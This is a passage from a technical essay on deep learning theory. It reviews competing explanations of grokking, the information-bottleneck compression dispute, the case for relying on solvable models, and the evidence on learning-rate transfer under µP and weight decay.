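Other interventions also remove the delay. Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated it by keeping the norm small throughout training. *Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network until it performs moderately well, then uses its input embedding to initialise a larger one, which generalises without delay. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the singular values of each gradient matrix equal, much as Muon does, because the network may otherwise be too slow to learn the directions that matter for generalisation. These methods cannot all be reversing a single cause. A good initial embedding, for instance, would remove the delay regardless of why such embeddings are normally slow to form.

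### Changing the amount of data

All five accounts predict that more data helps, so the usual relation between dataset size and delay does little to distinguish between them. Ungrokking seemed to be a better test. Varma and colleagues trained a transformer on the full table for addition modulo 113, then continued training it on a subset. When the subset was smaller than a critical size, test accuracy fell from perfect to almost zero. As they had predicted, the critical size was nearly the same at every strength of weight decay they tried.

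They also looked for networks that would stop halfway, with both circuits about equally strong, an outcome their theory allowed but did not require. They trained 200 networks, each on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible pairs. At least six ended with partial generalisation after a delay, and many others spent millions of epochs at intermediate accuracy.

Predicting a new phenomenon before looking for it is good evidence, and few rival accounts have comparable evidence. But ungrokking does not require competing circuits. Suppose the linear student in Levi and colleagues' model has learned its teacher perfectly and then continues training, with weight decay, on fewer examples than there are input dimensions. Some directions no longer appear in the training set, so only weight decay acts on their weights, shrinking them to zero, and the student forgets those directions. If weight decay is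 weak, its strength affects how long this takes but not the final result. With a strict accuracy threshold, test accuracy falls sharply once there are too few examples.

Under the phase-transition account, one would also expect a reversal, because the preferred solution depends on the amount of data. In Rubin and colleagues' model, though, weight decay sets the typical size of the output weights in the absence of data, and the critical amount of data depends on that size. The transformers' insensitivity to weight decay therefore counts somewhat against applying the model to them directly. This is not a clean test, because the transformers were trained with AdamW and cross-entropy rather than to the noisy equilibrium that the theory assumes.

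### Which accounts remain live

No single explanation covers all the known cases. A survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), as summarised in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), found that support for the explanations varies with the task, architecture and training settings. Grokking does not always require the weight norm to fall, although the norm can still control the delay in some networks. Competition between circuits remains a good explanation for modular arithmetic with weight decay, where researchers have identified the circuit that generalises.

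The lazy-to-rich account has the best support from interventions across several kinds of network. However, the transition it describes is not necessary for the curve, since linear models also grok. The simple form of the linear explanation does not extend to modular addition, because standard kernel methods with fixed features do not generalise on that task. A first-order transition may still explain which solution the data favour, but its explanation of the delay needs testing in ordinary grokking experiments.

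*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model with one useful feature and many irrelevant ones, in which initialisation, signal strength, regularisation and the ratio of examples to dimensions jointly determine the delay. Even after the model has nearly learned the useful feature, leftover weight on the irrelevant ones can keep test accuracy below a chosen threshold. Feature learning and the statistical effect in the linear model could therefore each account for part of the delay in a single run.

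Inspecting a trained network may not show whether it grokked or improved steadily. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that had done each on the same two tasks. Both kinds learned the same features, although they could differ a lot in how efficiently they encoded them. Finding a general circuit at the end of training is therefore weak evidence about what delayed the circuit.

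Even defining grokking is harder in language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that pretraining usually passes over the data about once, so the model does not keep training for long on examples it has already fitted. The data are also mixed and partly redundant, and performance on different tasks improves at different times.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, avoid this problem by using pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. For each pair, they identify the shortest phrase that captures the contrast, and they use the model's exposure to such phrases to create stand-ins for training and validation sets. They find delayed generalisation in five grammatical phenomena, after which the model's internal representations predict grammaticality better. These results show that a similar delay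 occurs in pretraining, but they do not favour any of the five accounts, because the study compares checkpoints without changing a proposed cause.

### Two phases of information

A similar dispute began in 2017, when Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed a general theory of how networks learn in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. It builds on the information bottleneck, the idea that a good representation keeps the information in the input that helps predict the label and discards the rest. They measured this information with mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. For a hidden layer T, I(T;Y) is the information it provides about the label Y, and I(X;T) is the information it provides about the input X.

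Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks with tanh activations and 12 binary inputs, which allow 4,096 input patterns. In a short first phase, information about the label rose. In a much longer second phase, information about the input fell. They called this second phase compression and argued that it was the reason deep networks generalise. They attributed it to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which they thought erased irrelevant details of the input.

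The measurement depends on how activations are binned. A network without internal noise computes T exactly from X. If all 4,096 patterns produce different activations, T identifies the pattern and I(X;T) is always log₂4,096 = 12 bits, however close together the activations are. To get a number that changes, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range into 30 bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical.

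Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, showed how this can produce compression. Take one neuron with a standard Gaussian input and a weight w that grows during training. With bins of width 1/15, which divide the range of tanh into 30, the binned output contains the following information about the input:

| Weight w | tanh neuron | ReLU neuron |
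|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 1 | 4.9 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 3 | 3.5 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 10 | 2.0 bits | 5.1 bits |

As the weight grows, the tanh output first spreads over the bins and then piles up near −1 and +1, where the function is flat. The measured information therefore rises and then falls, like the published curve, even though the neuron isn't learning a task. A ReLU neuron's output keeps spreading over more bins, so its measured information only rises.

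Saxe and colleagues then tested the proposed causes in whole networks. The compression phase disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU, but it remained when they trained tanh networks on the full dataset at every step, which eliminates sampling noise. They also studied deep linear networks, where they could calculate the information exactly after adding noise for the analysis. These networks generalised well without compressing the input overall. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the linear networks did discard information about that part, but they did so while fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards.

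### The reply and the clustering result

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the paper's public review that ReLU networks also compress if the information is estimated properly. They were right to question the estimates, because ReLU's output has no upper limit and any choice of bins is therefore somewhat arbitrary. If the bins in the example above widened in proportion to the neuron's output, the measured information would stay constant instead of rising.

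Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, estimated information using bins that adapt to the activations. They found compression in some networks whose activation functions do not saturate, so compression does not require a function that flattens at its ends, as tanh does. But the amount of compression varied greatly between random initialisations, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalisation. These results support the defenders on ReLU, but not their claim that compression is a general phase of learning.

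Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) largely resolved the measurement question in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. They added a small amount of noise to every neuron during both training and measurement, which makes I(X;T) finite and meaningful, and developed an estimator with proven accuracy. Compression did occur in some of these networks, because the representations of inputs from the same class moved closer together until the noise made them hard to distinguish. In networks without noise, the binned estimate had been tracking the same clustering rather than a loss of information.

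Clustering is a real change in the network, so the original curves were not merely a calculation error. Saturation can cause clustering by pushing activations into a few corners of their range. But clustering is a geometric property that depends on the scale of measurement, so it does not support the claim that noisy training erases information. The linear networks also showed that a network can generalise without clustering in this way.

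In both disputes, researchers matched a curve before testing its cause in the networks they wanted to explain. Weight norm fell as some networks grokked, and binned information fell as tanh networks improved, but other factors changed at the same time. To separate these factors, researchers had to change the output scale while keeping the initial weights (for grokking) or remove the training noise while keeping tanh (for compression). They have now run such experiments on grokking in small networks, but the evidence from language-model pretraining is still observational. A reduced model that reproduced the delay there would, for now, match the curve without establishing its cause.

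## The case for and against relying on solvable models

Researchers made progress on grokking partly because the networks were small enough to retrain many times. Retraining the largest language models that often would cost too much, so anyone who applies a solvable model to them has to argue that its predictions carry over.

### From the reduced network to the full one

The argument needs four premises:

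1. The full network contains the mechanism that the reduced model describes.
2. The terms that the model neglects stay small throughout the period the prediction covers.
3. No component that the theorist dropped offers a faster way to lower the loss.
4. The real data share the statistics that drive the reduced model.

The best way to test a proposed mechanism is to change one of its parts. Singh and colleagues did this by fixing parts of an induction circuit from the start of training. If the plateau had stayed the same length, they would have had to look for another cause.

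The terms a solvable model neglects must be small compared with the terms it keeps, and near a saddle the kept terms are themselves tiny. Suppose a weight starts at 0.0001 and grows as da/dt = a, reaching 0.1 at t = 6.9. If a neglected component adds a constant push of 0.001, the weight reaches 0.1 at t = 4.5, about a third sooner. The push is only a hundredth of the final weight, but at the start it is ten times as large as the term in the model. Researchers can record such ratios during a real run. For a linearised network, they can measure how much the kernel has changed, and for gradient flow, how close the sharpness is to 2/η.

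A dropped component can spoil a prediction even when the mechanism is present. A skip connection, for example, can let the full network leave a plateau much sooner than a model without one predicts. To detect such a shortcut, researchers can divide the fall in the loss among the components. Under gradient flow,

dL/dt = −Σ_c |∇_c L|²,

where ∇_c L is the gradient with respect to the weights of component c. Adding up each term over time gives that component's share of a drop. For other optimisers with small steps, the gradient multiplied by the actual change in the weights gives a similar estimate.

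Researchers can test a solvable model's assumptions about the data by training the full network once on the real data and once on artificial data that match the real data only in the statistics the model uses. Refinetti and colleagues did this with Gaussian copies of CIFAR-10. The assumptions are adequate until the two learning curves separate.

A prediction can come true even when one of the premises fails. But such a prediction is not faithful, and there is less reason to expect it to hold when the architecture next changes.

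### The case for solving simple models first

Nam and colleagues want researchers to explore what the layered structure of networks can explain before turning to activation functions. Their central idea is feedback between layers, where the size of one layer sets how fast the others learn. They use it to explain grokking, the lazy and rich regimes, the sudden emergence of abilities, and neural collapse. In neural collapse, the last hidden layer ends up giving nearly the same output for all images of a class. For example, an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 finishes with ten clusters, one for each class.

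Nam and colleagues explain the clusters by starting from the labels. With c classes, the labels form a matrix of rank c, so the last layer of a linear network needs only rank c. If the layers start out balanced, the conservation law gives the layer before it the same rank, so the features occupy only c directions, however wide the network is. Nam and colleagues describe this derivation as non-rigorous and cite formal versions. But Simon and colleagues cite a different explanation, that the clusters are the best arrangement under cross-entropy loss with a little weight decay. The first explanation depends on the path training takes and the second on where it ends, so seeing the clusters in a trained network does not favour either.

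However, a linear model can show that a phenomenon does not require activation functions, as the linear student did for grokking. Nam and colleagues accept that other phenomena may depend on activation functions. They suggest adding the nonlinearity back as a small correction, much as physicists do to extend solvable systems.

Simon and colleagues argue more broadly that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, a mathematical theory of training modelled on physics. Solvable settings are one of their five lines of evidence. The others are informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that people choose before training), and behaviour that many different networks share. They compare solvable networks to the hydrogen atom, which gave physicists intuition for more complicated systems. They also argue that any complete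 theory of deep learning would have to include the solvable cases.

Simon and colleagues do not expect a full theory of language models soon, but think "local theories" of individual parts can be useful before then. They also want the theory's limits stated explicitly, and expect it to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. This somewhat weakens the case for relying on solvable models, most of which are small and handcrafted. If such networks often behave differently from realistic ones, they are less reliable guides to how realistic networks train.

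### Doubts about usefulness and selection

*Quick Paper Review*, a critical review on a web forum, accepts that there will be some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer mainly complains that researchers have mostly used learning mechanics to explain phenomena they already knew about. Deep learning engineers had told the reviewer that these theories did not help them with language models. The reviewer also points out that the programme does not try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, which limits its value for auditing.

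The review makes an exception for the rules for scaling hyperparameters, but adds that people could have found them by experiment or with a simple toy model. This is a fair objection to the elaborate mathematics behind the rules but a poor one to solvable models, because the toy model, a multilayer linear network, is itself solvable.

Three days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the reviewer partly withdrew the criticism. After more reading, the reviewer now saw the scaling rules as the product of a longer tradition that included the mean-field limit and earlier work on how signals travel through random networks. That tradition had made falsifiable predictions that held up in practice. The reviewer still thought theorists were far from explaining why trained networks generalise or which features they learn.

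In the comments on the original review, one reader took the theory's weak connection to leading language models as a sign that the missing explanation lies in the data. The reviewer replied that a 2016 result had already shown that the learning rule is not enough to explain generalisation. Networks can fit completely random labels, so the theory has to refer to the task. The reviewer also saw no reason to assume that a theory of data would be more useful. Simon and colleagues think both theories are necessary.

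A different worry is that theorists choose their settings because they can solve them. They assume whitened inputs, balanced layers and merged attention matrices to simplify the equations, not because real networks have them. If theorists then look for phenomena that such models reproduce, and mostly publish the matches, the models will look more reliable than they are. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) describes a related "transfer gap", in which theorems about idealised limits seldom come with testable predictions about real models, so experiments cannot refute them.

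A model chosen for convenience can still be right, but researchers should test its convenient assumptions first. Liu points out that they can simplify the network and the data independently. For the student whose toy image generator was hard to connect to the original, he suggested keeping the complex network and reducing the data to ten images, one per class. Researchers can train a complex network on simple data to see whether a dropped component matters, or a simple network on complex data to test their assumptions about the data.

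### A rule for making networks wider

The best practical argument for the theory is the maximal update parametrisation, or µP. It specifies how the initial weights and learning rates should change with a network's width so that every layer keeps learning features at about the same pace.

A hidden layer computes Wh, where h has n entries of ordinary size. Each entry of Wh is a sum of n products. The weights are random at the start, so the products partly cancel and the sum grows only like √n. Initial weights of size 1/√n therefore keep the sum at order one, meaning its size doesn't depend on n.

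Training updates add up differently because the gradient of W contains h as a factor, so the weight changes line up with h and the n products reinforce one another. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, which changes the result by about nη. To keep this change at order one, η has to shrink like 1/n.

The output layer also needs smaller initial weights, because changes in the hidden features line up with those weights too. For Adam, the rules are:

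| Weights | Initial size, standard | Initial size, µP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Constant | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 1/√n | Constant | 1/n |
| Output | 1/√n | 1/n | Constant | 1/n |

In transformers, µP also divides attention scores by the dimension d of the queries and keys instead of the usual √d, because these become correlated during training. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) derives µP's scaling more simply, by requiring the largest singular value of each weight matrix, and of its update, to scale as the square root of the ratio of outputs to inputs.

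A linear network is enough to show what goes wrong without µP. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, use f(x) = (V·U)x, where x is a single number and U and V each contain n weights. The entries of U start at about 1 and those of V at about 1/√n. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate 1, V becomes V + θU and U becomes U + θV, where θ depends on the error. The new output contains the term θU·U, which is about θn. In µP, the entries of V start at about 1/n, and the learning rates are 1/n for V and n for U. For x = 1 and θ = 0.1, the first step has these effects:

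| Scaling | Output change, n = 128 | Output change, n = 8,192 | Hidden feature change, n = 128 | Hidden feature change, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.9 | 819 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Standard, all learning rates divided by n | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00007 | 0.0000001 |
| µP | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Dividing all the learning rates by the width n stops the output from blowing up, but the hidden features then hardly change, as in the lazy regime. With µP, the output and the hidden features each change by an amount that doesn't depend on width.

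Engineers can use a coordinate check to test whether a network is scaled correctly. They train copies of the network at several widths for a few steps and record the typical size of the entries in each layer's output. If the scaling is right, these sizes are about the same at every width. If a layer's entries grow or shrink as the network gets wider, its scaling is wrong, and engineers can find the mistake before starting an expensive run.

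### Tuning a small model to train a large one

If features change at the same pace at every width, the best learning rate should stay about the same. Engineers could then tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues first tested this on image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate stayed the same across widths with µP but shifted by about a factor of ten with standard scaling, where the best rate for the smallest network made the largest one perform very badly.

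They then applied the method to language models. With settings tuned on a model with 13 million parameters, they outperformed the published results of BERT-large, which has 350 million. All the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With settings tuned on a model with 40 million parameters, they outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run.

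These comparisons show that the method works at scale, but they are less informative about µP itself because developers tuned the published models with varying care. The experiments across widths are better evidence because they compare the two scalings directly. For transformers, *Tensor Programs V* also reports transfer across depth, batch size, sequence length and training time, though with some caveats and no theoretical justification. Settings that control regularisation, such as dropout and weight decay, do not transfer.

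Developers of large models adopted the idea. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that supports his research, Simon said that µP was widely used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and that versions of it are now part of how people think about scaling. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that several open language models used variants of µP and that the developers of Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP.

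### Where the explanation stops holding

Kosson and colleagues tested the reasoning behind µP as well as its results. They write the relative change in a layer's output as

relative output change = alignment ratio × relative weight change.

The alignment ratio measures how strongly a layer's updates line up with its inputs, relative to how strongly its weights do. µP assumes this ratio grows like the square root of the width. For a network four times as wide, the ratio would double, so µP halves the relative weight change to compensate.

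This assumption held only briefly during the training of LLaMA language models. The ratio soon fell to about one at every width, so µP's smaller updates made wide networks change their features too slowly.

The main reason is batch size. Each token in the batch contributes to the update. A token's own contribution lines up perfectly with its input. Contributions from other tokens line up with that input only by chance, so each has an effect weaker by a factor of about √n, where n is the network's width. With about a million tokens per batch and a width of 2,048, the other tokens' combined effect would still be about 23 times as large as the token's own if the gradients of different tokens were unrelated. Early in training, however, these gradients are similar enough that the updates still line up well with the inputs.

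The infinite-width theory keeps the batch size fixed while the width grows, so it leaves out a term that becomes large in practice. Simon and colleagues note that when two quantities grow together, the limit can depend on their ratio.

Learning rates still transferred well in these experiments, as long as the researchers used a particular form of weight decay. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. After enough training, the relative weight change settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ). If engineers divide η by the increase in width and multiply λ by the same factor, the product stays the same, so the relative weight change ends up equal at every width. This overrides µP's reduction and matches what the measured alignment requires. If they leave λ unchanged, the reduction persists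 and the learning rate transfers poorly in longer runs.

This leaves µP with the lesser role of shrinking the early updates of wide networks, much like a learning rate warm-up, in which engineers start with a low rate and raise it gradually. Kosson and colleagues largely reproduced the benefit without µP by adding an exponential warm-up, although training was less stable at high learning rates. A linear warm-up over half the run did not work as well. In these experiments, the prediction that learning rates transfer was correct, but the original explanation applied only to the start of training. A coordinate check would not have revealed the problem because it covers only the first few steps.

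Other work supports this picture but gives weight decay a less central role. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) also describes the existing theory as applying mainly near initialisation, and *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research that found the benefit mostly early in training. But *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that some very stable scalings transfer reliably without weight decay, and that weight decay alone cannot fix unstable ones. Weight decay made the loss of larger models easier to predict, but at a fixed number of steps it raised the loss at very large widths. Transfer became less robust when the amount of training grew with model size in the most compute-efficient proportion, the case that matters most to developers.

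The rule can also fail outright. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which applies µP to networks for particle physics, reports clear instability when the learning rate was transferred to large networks.

There is still little proof that transfer should work at ordinary widths. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory describes what happens as width goes to infinity, while how useful transfer is depends on how quickly the best settings stabilise. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof of transfer across width covers linear networks. That proof, *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), uses gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with Adam or its variants.

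### Why this prediction travelled well

µP asks much less of the theory than a prediction of when a plateau will end. It concerns only how the best learning rate changes with width, and engineers find the rate itself by experiment. Unknown constants that depend on the architecture or the data affect the small and the large model alike, so they mostly cancel.

The small model also has the same layers, data and optimiser as the large one, so three of the four premises are much easier to satisfy than when a linear network stands in for a transformer. The main risk is that something neglected at small width becomes important at large width. In the interview, Simon compared the method to building a scale model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineers know how stresses change with size.

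Small errors in a transferred learning rate also do little harm, because the loss changes little with the rate near its best value. An error in the growth rate of a small weight, by contrast, compounds for as long as the plateau lasts.

The success of µP is only modest evidence for relying on solvable models in general. The linear network helped theorists find µP, but engineers trust it because they can test it on the architecture they want to train. µP also does not predict which features a network learns or whether it learns them in stages.

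### Naming the signature in advance

Diaz-Rodriguez proposes making other theoretical ideas testable in the same way. From each idea, a theorist should derive a signature, which is a measurable pattern expected in a modern network, and then design an experiment specifically to look for it. The experiment should vary something that the idea predicts will change the pattern and something that it predicts will not.

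The linearised network is one example. Its signature is that a real network's predictions follow the linearised ones early in training, more closely at greater width, and then drift away as the features change. Including the drift is useful because it commits the theorist to saying when the idea should stop working.

Diaz-Rodriguez's proposal is lenient in some respects. It accepts coarse patterns, such as a quantity that usually increases, and allows exceptions. This is sensible for large, noisy networks, but rival explanations often predict the same coarse pattern. The proposal also lets researchers use the simplest network that plausibly behaves like a modern one, which leaves the original problem of whether findings from a simple network transfer to modern ones.

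µP shows how specific a signature has to be. A constant best learning rate across widths looked like good evidence for the theory's account of feature learning, but the right weight decay can produce it even after the theory's assumptions have failed. Kosson and colleagues could separate the two explanations only by measuring the alignment between updates and inputs throughout training.
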